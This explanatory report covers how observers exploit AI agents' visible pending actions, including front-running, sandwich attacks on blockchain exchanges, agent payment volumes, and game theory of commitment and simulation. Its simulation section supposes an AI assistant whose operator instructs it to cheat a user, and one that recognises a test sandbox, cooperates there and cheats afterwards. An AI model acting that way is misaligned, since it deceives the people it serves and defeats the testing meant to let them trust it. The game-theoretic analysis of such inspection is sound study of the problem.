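# Exploitation of AI agents by other agents that observe their pending actions

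## What it means to exploit a pending action

AI agents are programs that choose and carry out actions for a person or an organisation, such as buying data, placing trades, making bookings and hiring other agents. Other systems can often read or guess these actions shortly before they take effect. A system that does so can act first and take some of the value the agent was about to secure for its owner. Stock traders call this front-running, and the practice is older than computers. Trading bots that follow fixed rules do it for profit on public blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly and anyone can read. Agents built on language models have entered these markets only recently, and there is much less evidence about them.

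In a hypothetical case, a woman who is moving house tells a language-model agent to hire a van for Saturday. The only van left in town costs £140. The agent posts its request on a booking exchange that other firms' software can read, and the rental company needs ninety seconds to check her driving licence before it confirms. A reseller's agent reads the request, books the van from an account that the company has already checked, and offers it to her for £200. She has to move out by Saturday night, so she pays. The reseller has gained £60 at her expense without breaking into any system.

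Her agent's request was a *pending action*, an action that an agent has decided on or sent but that has not yet taken effect. The ninety seconds were its *exposure window*, the time between when another system can first read or infer the action and when the action takes effect. The reseller's agent was the *observer*, a system that reads or infers another agent's pending action and can act on it. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, distinguishes language-model agents that plan and execute their own transactions from trading bots that follow fixed rules. Either kind of program can be the observer or the victim.

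### The conditions for exploitation

The reseller's profit rested on five conditions, and it disappears if any one of them fails.

The reseller's agent could read the request. If the mover's agent had sent it only to the rental company, the reseller would have had no reason to buy a van it did not need. Keeping the request secret may not be enough, though. If an agent has just collected quotes for packing boxes and a parking permit, others can probably guess that it is about to hire a van, and even the timing and size of encrypted messages can reveal an agent's next step.

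The observer also had time to respond. If the company confirmed bookings within a hundredth of a second, a language-model agent that needs a few seconds to answer would be too late, but a fixed-rule bot on a nearby server might still be in time. Whether an exposure window is long enough to exploit therefore depends on how fast the observer can act.

Besides knowledge and time, the reseller needed a way to get ahead of the mover's agent. If the company had dealt with customers strictly in order of arrival and finished checking one before looking at the next, the reseller could have followed the whole transaction and still been second in line. Its pre-checked account let it go first. In other settings, an agent can get ahead through a faster connection, a higher fee, or control of the queue.

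Exploitation also requires a conflict of interest. An observer profits at the owner's expense only if the good is scarce or the owner's action moves the price. If the yard had held forty vans at a fixed price, the reseller's booking would have taken nothing from anyone.

Finally, the mover could not change course. If her agent had learned at once that the van was gone and had found another in the next town for £145, the reseller would have been left with a van and no buyer. Blockchain traders arrange a crude way to change course in advance by setting a slippage limit, the worst price they will accept before the trade cancels itself. The limit caps the loss but doesn't prevent it, because an observer can still push the price up to the limit. So this condition can hold in part, in which case the exploitation is reduced but not eliminated.

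Most proposals for protecting agents target one of these conditions. For instance, encryption makes a pending action harder to read, and ordering rules make it harder to overtake.

### Kinds of exploitation, and two things that resemble it

Front-running, in the broad sense, means acting ahead of a known or predicted pending action to profit from it. In the standard example, a broker's client wants to buy 400,000 shares. Before placing the order, the broker buys 20,000 shares for itself at $100. The client's order lifts the price to $102, and the broker sells its shares at $101.75 for a profit of $35,000.

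The van reseller pre-empted the mover's agent by taking the scarce item itself, rather than profiting from a price movement. An observer may also copy a pending action. For example, a bot finds a profitable trade and sends it to a public queue, and a second bot submits the same trade with a higher fee and its own address as the beneficiary. The first bot loses the reward for its search.

Back-running means acting immediately after the pending action. A large purchase on one exchange leaves the price there higher than elsewhere, and the next trader collects the difference. This often costs the buyer nothing, because the purchase has already gone through. A sandwich attack combines front-running and back-running. *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (Ye, Xu and Wu, 2026) describes an attacker who buys before the victim, lets the victim buy at the raised price, and sells immediately afterwards.

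None of these changes the victim's decision, as prompt injection does. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page or a message, and the language model that reads it treats the text as an instruction and makes a different decision. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of more than 300 works, lists both dangers in its threat model, but they need largely different remedies. For example, the agent that lost the van would still have lost it even if it had been immune to prompt injection.

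Racing on public news is also different from exploiting a pending action. If the railway announces a strike and two agents rush for the last van, the faster one wins without using any information about the other. A useful test is whether the winner would have acted the same way if the other agent had never decided anything. The winner of a race on news would have, whereas the reseller would not have wanted a van at all.

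### From the broker's desk to the public queue

The term "front-running" goes back to trading houses where clerks carried paper orders from desk to desk. A broker who knew of a large order could run ahead of the clerk and buy first, a practice many markets now forbid. The broker was an insider who could see the order because a client had entrusted it to him.

Electronic markets made it easier to exploit a pending order without betraying a client. When a fund splits a large order across several exchanges, the pieces arrive at slightly different times. A trading firm with a faster connection can see the first piece execute, infer that more are coming, and reach the remaining exchanges before they do. The firm isn't acting for the fund and has seen only what the exchange published.

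Public blockchains went further and made the queue of pending transactions visible to anyone. Ye and colleagues credit *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian and colleagues, 2019) with formalising maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit available from including, excluding or reordering transactions in a block (the batch in which a blockchain records them).

On Ethereum, where much of this trading happens, a transaction starts in the sender's wallet software, which records the instruction (for example, to swap one token for another at a set price or better), adds a fee, and signs it with the sender's private key. The wallet sends the transaction to a node, one of the computers that run the network. The node checks the signature and the balance, then passes the transaction to its neighbours, which pass it on in turn, so machines all over the world soon hold a copy. Each node keeps the transaction in its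 *mempool*, a waiting area for unconfirmed transactions that anyone who runs a node can read in full.

Bots continuously scan the mempool, calculate how each waiting transaction would affect prices, and compose their own transactions to go before or after it. The network adds a block about every twelve seconds. Specialised firms called *block builders* choose which transactions go in and in what order, and bots pay them for good positions. The builders then bid to have their blocks used, and the validator whose turn it is to propose a block normally takes the highest bid. The transactions take effect only when the network accepts the block, and they run one after another in the order the builder chose.

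Paying a higher fee matters much more in this procedure than arriving early. A sender who changes their mind can issue a replacement with a higher fee, but a builder may still include the original, and the sender cannot reverse it afterwards. Algithami contrasts this with an ordinary web service, where a mistaken request usually does little harm and the agent can simply repeat it, and advises agents to treat a public mempool as hostile. Observers there can routinely read a pending transaction, respond before it executes, and get their own transaction placed ahead of it. Whether a transaction is worth attacking then depends mostly on whether it moves a price or claims something scarce.

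Not every blockchain has such a queue. On Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, senders pass their transactions to a single operator, the sequencer, and only the operator can browse the waiting transactions.

An observer can also exploit an agent that is moving money between blockchains. The transfer shows on the first chain before the funds reach the second, so the observer can guess what the agent means to buy there and buy it first. Ye and colleagues cite measurements of traders who exploit price gaps between chains. Those who had to send funds across took 242 seconds on average, a very long time for a bot, while those who already held funds on both chains took 9 seconds. Ye and colleagues analyzed the attack but did not observe it, and their "AI agents" are equations and simulated trading rules, not language models.

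### What agents do today that exposes them

The best-documented thing agents do with money is pay for online services through x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. An agent requests a resource, the server replies with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary called the facilitator then broadcasts the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, points out that no person reviews the payment between signature and broadcast, so nobody can notice a bad price and cancel the purchase.

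Developers have grown comfortable letting agents spend money. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports findings by the analytics company Chainalysis on agents that receive an allowance in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar, and spend it on computing power, live web data and software checks. In late 2025, the median wallet waited 73 days after receiving money before it paid for anything. By the third quarter of 2026, the median wait was only 18 minutes.

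It is hard to establish how much money moves this way. Ye and colleagues write that by early 2026 agents had completed over 140 million payments worth $43 million, about 31 cents each, but they cite no source there. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain company's blog, attributes the same figures to Circle's global head of markets, who reportedly released them in March 2026 for the preceding nine months. Circle issues USDC and has since announced wallets, a marketplace and a small-payments service for agents (Circle, 2026). If the blog's attribution is right, the figures come from a company with products to sell to the agents whose payments it counted.

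Independent researchers have found payments on a similar scale in the ledger. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments worth $44.1 million on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, an average of 32 cents. That average is misleading because a small number of wallets account for nearly all the value. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, found 11.64 million payments worth $639,049 in thirty days on the same network, or between five and six cents each. Chainalysis put more than 87% of payments below ten cents.

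Few of these entries look like an agent buying something from a stranger. Ling and colleagues traced where the money came from and where it went. In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. In another 64%, the payer and recipient belonged to the same cluster of linked wallets, which might be a sham or a platform's internal bookkeeping. The value that reached independent sellers is between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The range is so wide because the blockchain doesn't record who controls a wallet. Facilitators pay the network fees, so anyone with a reason to inflate the count can do so almost for free. Fees for all 136.7 million payments totaled about $356,000.

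Hodge estimated how much of the payment volume comes from agents rather than ordinary scripts. He started with $52.7 million across three blockchains since May 2025 and removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. The true share may be higher, because his tests count a wallet as an agent's only if its payments vary in amount. As he acknowledges, they would miss an agent that buys one service repeatedly. Visa gives a different total, about $15.0 million in adjusted volume over 109.6 million x402 transactions. None of these estimates supports the claim that agents already trade with one another on a large scale.

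Even the genuine payments are poor targets, because the signature fixes the recipient and the amount, the price does not move, and a seller of web data can serve the next customer just as well. But the payments leave a public record of which services an agent buys and when. An agent that paid for a token's live price shortly before each trade in that token would reveal its trades in advance.

Agents could be more exposed when they negotiate or hire. Mao and colleagues describe AP2, a protocol in which agents exchange "payment intents", machine-readable descriptions of the outcome a buyer wants, before either side commits. They also describe ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard under which a job is first open, then funded, then submitted for evaluation. An open job on a public ledger would show every rival what the client needs before the client has hired anyone. If only a few contractors can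 do the work, a rival could hire them first, and the client would be in the mover's position. According to the same survey, as of early 2026 AP2 had no widely adopted implementation and ERC-8183 had only limited use, so for now this exposure exists mainly in designs.

Trading agents can be exploited this way without wide adoption of any new protocol. A language-model agent that swaps tokens through a public mempool is exposed in the same way as the human traders and fixed-rule bots already using it, because the bots that scan the mempool need only the transaction, regardless of who or what signed it.

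## When being seen costs an agent and when it helps

An agent can be exploited when others see what it is about to do, as when bots scan a mempool and profit from reading other people's transactions. But some bargains are open only to an agent whose behaviour the other side can see in advance. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives exact conditions for when being seen hurts an agent and when it helps. Most of what follows consists of theorems about idealised players, which apply to language-model agents and fixed-rule bots only as far as those programs behave like the players in the theorems.

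### Matching pennies with an observer

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. Suppose an agent's owner wins 1 from an observer when the choices differ and loses 1 when they match. The woman hiring a van would face a similar game if two yards each had one van left and the reseller had time to book only one.

An agent that always chose heads would lose to any observer that had noticed the habit. If the agent tosses a fair coin instead, the choices match half the time whatever the observer does, and the owner's expected payoff is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. This holds even if the observer knows the coin is fair. When both players toss fair coins, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

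An observer that can look at the coin after it lands will match it every time, and the owner's payoff falls to −1. If the observer instead reads the coin correctly with probability *q*, where *q* is at least one half, the owner loses 1 with probability *q* and wins 1 with probability 1 − *q*, for an average loss of 2*q* − 1. An observer that is right 60% of the time wins an average of 0.20 a round, and one that is right 90% of the time wins 0.80.

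Weighting the coin doesn't help the owner. If it lands heads 90% of the time and the observer's reading is 80% accurate, the observer does best to guess heads every time, even when the reading is tails, and is right in 90% of rounds. With milder weightings, the observer does best to follow its reading and is right with probability *q*, as before. Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024), in *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games*, analyse a general version where the follower knows the leader's probabilities and gets a noisy view of the leader's action. They prove that an equilibrium always exists.

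An agent with more options has more to lose from being seen. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a guessing game in which each player picks a whole number between 1 and *N*. The owner pays 1 if the numbers match and receives 1 if they don't. With ten numbers, an observer that can't see the agent's number guesses right one time in ten, so the owner gains 0.80 on average. An observer that sees the number wins every round, so being seen reduces the owner's average payoff by 1.80, compared with 1 in matching pennies. Both games are *zero-sum*, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. The paper proves that in any zero-sum game, giving one player the option of paying to see the other's choice never leaves that player worse off in equilibrium, or the other better off.

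### Seeing the rule and seeing the choice

An observer that knows an agent decides by flipping a fair coin knows the agent's rule, but it learns the realised choice only if it sees the coin land. Security patrols are a practical example of this difference. Conitzer (2016) explains in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* that the usual model lets an attacker watch a defender repeatedly and learn how often each action occurs before attacking. The attacker learns how often guards visit each gate, but not where they will be tonight.

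It also matters when the random draw takes place. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If a player sends a robot that draws one of the three moves at random during the game, an opponent who inspects its program learns only that each move has a one-in-three chance. If the player instead picks at random among three robots, one for each move, an opponent who inspects the chosen robot's program learns the move itself, even though both methods produce each move equally often.

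A transaction in a public mempool shows the action an agent has chosen, after any randomisation has already happened. The agent's instructions, or a long record of its behaviour, reveal more about the rule it uses to choose. If the agent never randomises, knowing that rule and the circumstances is equivalent to seeing its next action.

### A game in which being seen pays

*Computing the optimal strategy to commit to* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) gives an example of a player who gains by being seen. The same payoffs could arise between a purchasing agent that either haggles or pays the list price and a supplier that keeps either a small or a large stock. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the agent's owner and the second is the supplier's.

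| | Small stock | Large stock |
|---|---|---|
| Agent haggles | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Agent pays list price | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Haggling earns the owner 1 more than paying the list price, whatever the supplier does. The supplier can work this out, so it keeps a small stock, and the owner gets 2. If the agent instead binds itself to pay the list price and the supplier can verify this, the supplier prefers a large stock, which earns it 1 rather than 0, and the owner gets 3. Game theorists use the term *commitment* for binding oneself to an action or a rule so that others can rely on it. The agent must give up the option of haggling, because if it could still haggle after the supplier had built up a large stock, it would, and the supplier would be right to keep a small one.

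The owner can do better still if the agent visibly commits to tossing a fair coin between haggling and paying the list price, and the supplier has to choose its stock before the coin lands. Either stock then earns the supplier ½ on average. If the supplier breaks the tie in the owner's favour and keeps a large stock, the owner gets ½ × 4 + ½ × 3 = 3.5 on average. The agent can also remove the tie by paying the list price 51% of the time, which makes a large stock strictly better for the supplier and still earns the owner 3.49. Part of the owner's gain comes from the supplier, whose payoff falls from 1 to about ½.

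*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves the general result. In a finite two-player game, one player, the leader, commits to any strategy, including a random mixture, and the other player, the follower, always chooses a best reply. The leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as the leader's Nash equilibrium payoffs when both players move at once. The same holds against correlated equilibria, in which a trusted adviser privately recommends a move to each player. The result compares sets because ties can give either version of the game several equilibrium payoffs.

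This theorem is consistent with matching pennies, where a leader can commit to a fair coin and get 0, as before. The leader loses 1 only when the observer sees how the coin landed, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The guarantee applies only to the leader, not the follower. Von Stengel and Zamir report that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players, so an agent on a public network with many observers can't assume the guarantee holds.

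### When the observer's view is imperfect

The supplier in the example could verify the commitment without error. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the advantage of moving first. His example has the same incentives as the supplier game. Each of the leader's four payoffs is 2 higher there, and the follower has the same reasons to prefer one reply to the other. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through Bagwell's example by computer.

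Suppose the supplier receives a report of the agent's decision that is wrong 1% of the time. If the supplier is certain that the agent will pay the list price, it will dismiss a report of haggling as an error and keep a large stock anyway. Because the stock stays large, the agent can earn its owner 4 instead of 3 by haggling, so the supplier's certainty was a mistake. If neither side randomises, the only equilibrium is for the agent to haggle and the supplier to ignore the report. The same argument works for any error rate above zero.

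van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which the players randomise. With a 1% error rate, there is an equilibrium in which the agent pays the list price 99% of the time. The supplier always keeps a large stock when the report says "list price", and does so 49% of the time when it says "haggle". Because the agent does occasionally haggle, the supplier has a reason to take the report seriously. And because the supplier takes it seriously, haggling earns the agent no more than paying. The owner gets 2.99 on average, almost the full 3, and would still get about 2.88 if the report were wrong 10% of the time. Turocy finds that this kind of equilibrium survives as long as the report is right at least three times in four. Bagwell's equilibrium survives alongside it, however, so the mathematics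 alone doesn't settle which one the players will reach.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the dispute with 120 economics students in Berlin, who played a similar game for money over five rounds. With a perfect signal, leaders chose the commitment move 77% of the time. With 1% noise, they chose it 83% of the time, and 19 out of 20 did so in the last round. With 10% noise, they chose it only 51% of the time on average, but the rate rose with practice, and in a separate ten-round session with 22 students, 9 of the 11 leaders were choosing it by the end. Followers mostly trusted the signal. In the noisy games, they replied to a signal of commitment as if it were false in only 16 of 212 cases.

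That is good evidence that people can keep the benefit of commitment under noise, but programs that learn by trial and error may behave differently. An analysis co-authored by Schlag (2001) applied a wide variety of learning and evolutionary processes to Bagwell's game and found that almost all of them allow the outcome in which the first mover has no advantage. For games with many players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, prove that, barring coincidences in the payoffs, slight noise leaves at least one outcome of the noiseless game approximately intact, though it may not be the one the leader wanted.

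Often the observer has to infer the agent's rule from a limited number of past actions. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that the observer's uncertainty can help or hurt the agent. In one zero-sum example, the agent does better than it would if the observer knew its rule exactly, and this advantage shrinks as the observer sees more actions. In an example where their interests only partly conflict, any uncertainty about the rule hurts the agent.

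Looking may also cost something. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, a small cost of looking can eliminate the value of commitment in many standard games of business competition, because a follower confident of what it would find has no reason to pay to look, and a leader that expects this has no reason to keep its commitment. The value returns if the players are only imperfectly rational.

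### Paying to simulate another player

If the other player is a program, observing its pending action may mean running a copy of it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study games in which one player, the simulator, can learn exactly what the other will do, including the result of any random draw, for a fixed deduction from its payoff. The simulator then chooses the best reply. The simulated player doesn't learn whether it has been simulated, or can't react to it.

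In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and considers letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If Bobble has instructed the assistant to cooperate, it makes $50,000 in profit, which Alice and Bobble share equally. If Bobble has instructed it to cheat, Bobble takes all $150,000. Bobble would earn more by cheating Alice than by cooperating, so she declines and neither side earns anything.

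Bobble then shares enough of the assistant's source code for Alice to test it in a sandbox, at a cost of $7,000. In the new equilibrium, Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Alice runs the test five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly. These odds leave each side with no reason to change:

- When Alice trusts blindly, she earns 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250 on average. When she tests first, she earns 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000, which is also $16,250.
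- When Bobble cooperates, it earns $25,000. When it cheats, it gets away with $150,000 one time in six, which also averages $25,000.

A cheaper test makes Bobble cheat less but doesn't make Alice test more often. If the test costs $1,000, Bobble cheats 1% of the time and Alice's average profit rises to $23,750, but she still tests five times out of six. That rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cheating and cooperating, and it stays the same because the cost of the test doesn't affect Bobble's payoffs. At $20,000 a test, Alice's average profit would fall to zero.

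The result extends to *generalised trust games*. In these games, both players would do strictly better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to one action and the other could see it before replying. If simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, such a game has an equilibrium in which the simulator sometimes simulates and both players do strictly better than they would without simulation. This theorem assumes that whenever the simulator has several best replies, the other player does equally well under each. It doesn't guarantee that the players will reach this equilibrium; for example, if Bobble cheats often enough, Alice still walks out without testing.

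In another game, the ability to simulate hurts the simulator and helps the other player, even when simulation is free. Without simulation, the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1. If the simulator always looks first, the other player can choose an action it would otherwise avoid, knowing that the simulator will adapt to it. The simulator then gets 1 and the other player gets 2.

Cheap simulation can also hurt both the agent that simulates and the agent being simulated. Suppose two people are considering a business that would earn each of them 100, and one would keep her share in an account protected by a four-letter password. Without simulation, her partner would leave the account alone, because guessing among 456,976 possible passwords isn't worth the risk of prison. If he could simulate her choice of password, he could empty the account. She would foresee this and refuse the partnership,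 and both would lose the profit. In another constructed game, the players can profit only if simulation is neither free nor prohibitively expensive.

For games in general, they prove that deciding whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players is computationally hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every large game. The task is much easier when the payoffs contain no coincidental ties and simulation uses few resources, because the time needed to find every equilibrium then grows only in proportion to the size of the payoff table.

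All of this depends on the copy behaving like the original. Bobble could supply fake code or change the assistant after the test. A more capable assistant might recognise the sandbox, cooperate there and cheat afterwards. The paper acknowledges these weaknesses. An agent's owner may also have trade secrets it doesn't want inspected.

### When the simulator can't predict the random draw

Real programs can draw random numbers that an outsider can't predict. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues studied simulation that reveals only the probabilities of a program's actions, and found that some of the benefits of simulation disappear.

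In the paper's version of the trust game, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, who acts through a robot. Cooperation earns each of them $20,000, cheating moves $100,000 from Alice to Bob, and inspecting the robot costs Alice $2,000. Alice would lend to a robot that always cooperates, but she would probably also lend to one that cooperates 99% of the time, so Bob can keep lowering the rate. Since she has already paid for the inspection when she decides, lending is worthwhile as long as the robot cooperates more than 100/120, or about 83%, of the time. Bob therefore sends a robot at that threshold, which leaves Alice with no expected profit to cover the $2,000. She doesn't inspect, and without the threat of inspection Bob has no reason to cooperate, so she doesn't lend either. The paper proves that whenever the simulated player acts after seeing the simulator's move, this kind of simulation can't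 create an equilibrium that is better for both.

Alice does better if she can trust Bob partially, for example by using a safer but less profitable account. Partial trust earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her only $25,000 if it cheats, and the robot can't tell which kind of trust she chose. Bob now has to keep the cooperation rate at 75/85, or about 88%, because below that Alice would switch from full to partial trust and he would earn less. At 88%, full trust is worth about $5,900 to her, enough to pay for an inspection. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends the 88% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always cheats the other 8%. Alice inspects about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially without inspecting. She earns about $3,400 on average, and he earns about $17,200.

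Showing only the rule also solves the password problem. The nervous partner can let the other inspect a program that picks passwords at random, because the program reveals only that every password is equally likely. More generally, the paper proves that when cooperation depends on one side keeping something private, revealing the probabilities can be better for both sides than revealing the choice.

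In some papers, each side gets a view of the other. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies two agents that watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies programs that read each other's code.

### What decides whether being seen helps

Whether being seen helps or harms an agent depends on how far its interests conflict with the observer's and on whether the observer sees the agent's rule or its realised choice. The table gives the best average payoff that the agent's owner can get in equilibrium in three of the games above. In the trust game, the owner is Bob, Alice can only lend in full or walk away, and looking costs her $2,000. Looking is free in the other two games.

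| | Observer sees nothing | Observer sees the rule | Observer sees the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Supplier game | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Trust game | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |

In matching pennies, the players' interests conflict completely, and the observer can use the agent's choice only against it. In the supplier game, their interests conflict partly. The supplier's best reply to a committed agent is also what the owner wants, but the owner gains most if the supplier doesn't know when the agent will haggle. If the supplier could see each coin toss, it would keep a small stock whenever the agent was about to haggle, and the mixed strategy would earn the owner only 2.5, less than the 3 from having the agent always pay the list price. In the trust game, the problem is that Alice can't rely on Bob. Seeing the rule isn't enough to reassure her because it still lets him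 cheat.

A large trade waiting in a public mempool resembles the case in the right-hand column of the first row, because bots see the realised choice and profit by worsening the trader's price. The van booking is harder to classify because two parties read the same request. If the rental company knew the woman was certain to pay, it could hold the van for her, but the reseller would use that knowledge to book it first.

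## How a visible trade is exploited and what it costs

A bot that reads a pending trade on a blockchain exchange can often calculate exactly how much it can take from the trader. On many of these exchanges, a program holds a pool of two tokens and sets the price from the amounts in the pool, without keeping a list of buyers and sellers. In the most common design, the constant-product exchange, the pool holds *x* of one token and *y* of the other, and every trade must leave *x* × *y* unchanged. A trader who pays *q* of the first token therefore receives *yq* / (*x* + *q*) of the second. Each purchase leaves less of the second token in the pool, so the next buyer pays more.

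### A sandwich attack in numbers

Suppose a pool holds 1,000,000 USDC and 500 ETH (Ethereum's own currency) and charges no fee. The price is 2,000 USDC per ETH. A language-model agent sends a transaction that spends 20,000 USDC on ETH. At the starting price it would get 10 ETH, but its own order pushes the price up, so it can expect 500 × 20,000 / 1,020,000 = 9.804 ETH. This effect, called *price impact*, occurs even if no other agent sees the pending transaction. The agent sets a slippage limit of 1%, so it will accept as little as 9.706 ETH.

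A fixed-rule bot reads the transaction in the mempool and places one trade on each side of it:

1. The bot spends 5,088 USDC and receives 2.531 ETH. The pool now holds 1,005,088 USDC and 497.469 ETH.
2. The agent spends its 20,000 USDC and receives 9.706 ETH, the least it would accept. The pool now holds 1,025,088 USDC and 487.763 ETH.
3. The bot sells its 2.531 ETH for 5,292 USDC and makes a profit of 204 USDC.

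The bot calculates the size of its first purchase from the agent's limit. If the bot spends *a*, the agent receives 500,000,000 × 20,000 / ((1,000,000 + *a*)(1,020,000 + *a*)) ETH. This equals the agent's limit of 9.706 when *a* is about 5,088. If the bot spent any more, the agent's trade would automatically be cancelled, leaving the bot no trade to profit from.

All of the bot's profit comes from the agent. The agent paid 20,000 USDC for 9.706 ETH that would have cost 19,796 USDC in an untouched pool, and the bot kept the difference.

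Real pools charge a fee, often 0.3%. With a fee *f*, only (1 − *f*)*q* of the payment counts towards the trade, so the trader receives *y*(1 − *f*)*q* / (*x* + (1 − *f*)*q*) (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *EVAGE*). With a 0.3% fee, the agent expects 9.775 ETH and will accept as little as 9.677. The bot can now spend 5,103 USDC on its first purchase, but it pays the fee on both of its trades, and its profit falls to 172 USDC. From that it must still pay for its position in the block. The fee also protects small trades. If the agent spent less than about 3,000 USDC in this pool, no sandwich would make money, because the agent's trade would move the price too little to cover the bot's two fees.

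A tighter slippage limit leaves the bot less to take. The table shows the same trade under three limits.

| Slippage limit | Bot's largest first purchase, 0.3% fee | Bot's profit, no fee | Bot's profit, 0.3% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,103 USDC | 204 USDC | 172 USDC |
| 0.5% | 2,542 USDC | 102 USDC | 86 USDC |
| 0.1% | 507 USDC | 20 USDC | 17 USDC |

The second column also shows how much an innocent buyer can spend just ahead of the agent before the agent's trade fails. With a limit of 0.1%, the trade would fail if someone happened to buy 510 USDC worth of ETH a moment earlier. The agent would still owe the network fee and have to try again, possibly at a worse price and in view of the same bots. A tight limit therefore suits an agent that doesn't need to trade immediately.

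### How much traders lose

The blockchain records every trade but doesn't label attacks, so researchers have to recognise sandwiches by their pattern. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, searched Ethereum from September 2024 to October 2026 for two opposite trades by the same party around a third party's trade, in the same pool and block. The amount sold also had to be within 10% of the amount bought. He found 468,934 attacker transactions in the last quarter of 2024 and 126,651 in the third quarter of 2026. At two transactions per sandwich, sandwiches fell from about 78,000 a month to about 21,000. These counts are probably too low, because the rule misses sandwiches that don't pair one purchase with one sale.

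The Russian news article *Главный криптопаразит попал в ловушку* (Antipov, 2026) repeats estimates that there were 60,000 to 90,000 attacks a month between November 2024 and October 2025, and that they cost traders about $60 million a year. Antipov names no dataset for either figure. The monthly count is consistent with Wu's for late 2024, and the two figures imply an average loss of about $67 per attack.

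Dollar estimates like this can easily be wrong. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, an analysis on the forum of the MEV research company Flashbots, checked the dashboard of EigenPhi, a company that tracks sandwich attacks. For a thirty-day period in early 2026, the dashboard showed $4.749 million in profits for sandwich bots, 99% of it from three attacks. In one of them, the dashboard reported a $1.79 million loss for a user who had spent $1.44 on an obscure token, and the bot had made roughly nothing. The dashboard didn't account for the 90% fee that the token's contract took on every trade, so it credited the bot with leftover tokens that the bot didn't have and overstated their price.

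Correcting those three attacks cuts the average loss per sandwiched trade from about $98 to $22. The dashboard's averages imply about 62,000 attacks in the period, so traders lost about $1.4 million, or $17 million a year at the same rate. A few mispriced tokens can thus greatly distort a total, though the $60 million figure may still be right because it covers an earlier period. The dashboard's count is about three times Wu's monthly rate for the third quarter of 2026. The two sources may define a sandwich differently, or most of the decline may have come after March.

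The corrected loss is small relative to all trading, at 0.0037% of the volume on Ethereum's exchanges. But according to the same analysis, traders already send 95% of that volume through private channels, which keep it out of the public mempool. If the whole loss fell on the remaining 5%, it would be about 0.07% of that public volume, or $14 on a $20,000 trade.

A few operators carry out nearly all the attacks. The security company Blockaid estimates that a single bot, Jaredfromsubway, accounted for 70% of sandwich attacks on Ethereum, but it doesn't explain how it reached that number. In Wu's data, the fifty most active addresses made more than 98% of sandwich transactions in both the first and last full quarters. He can't confirm any one operator's share, because an operator can use many addresses.

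The number of active sandwich addresses fell from 207 to 133 over the same period, while the number of addresses that profit from price gaps between exchanges rose from 914 to 3,749. Wu attributes the difference to access, since anyone can find a price gap by reading public data, but a sandwich bot also has to see orders before they execute and get a block builder to place its trades around them. Base offers some support for this, since outsiders can't browse the queue there and Wu found only 50 sandwich contracts among 29,120 private trading contracts. On Ethereum, the move to private channels has probably also reduced the number of potential victims. Part of the fall may reflect the troubles of one bot, Jaredfromsubway, which lost millions of dollars just before the last quarter in Wu's comparison.

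### A $50 million order in a $73,000 pool

On 12 March 2026, a person using a phone tried to exchange $50.4 million in a dollar-pegged token for AAVE, the token of the lending service Aave. They received 327 AAVE, worth about $36,000. The press reported that a bot made $9.9 million by sandwiching the trade. The person does not appear to have used an AI agent, but an agent with the same instructions could have made the same mistake.

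The order went through CoW Swap, a trading service on which competing programs called solvers look for the best route. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026) compares the two organisations' explanations. Aave blamed an illiquid market. CoW Swap agreed that the market was thin but also listed failures of its own. An outdated technical limit rejected the best quotes, which would have returned $5–6 million, though even those meant a loss of about 90%. The only quote within the limit offered about 329 AAVE. Another solver then found a better route and won two auctions, but never submitted the trade to the blockchain.

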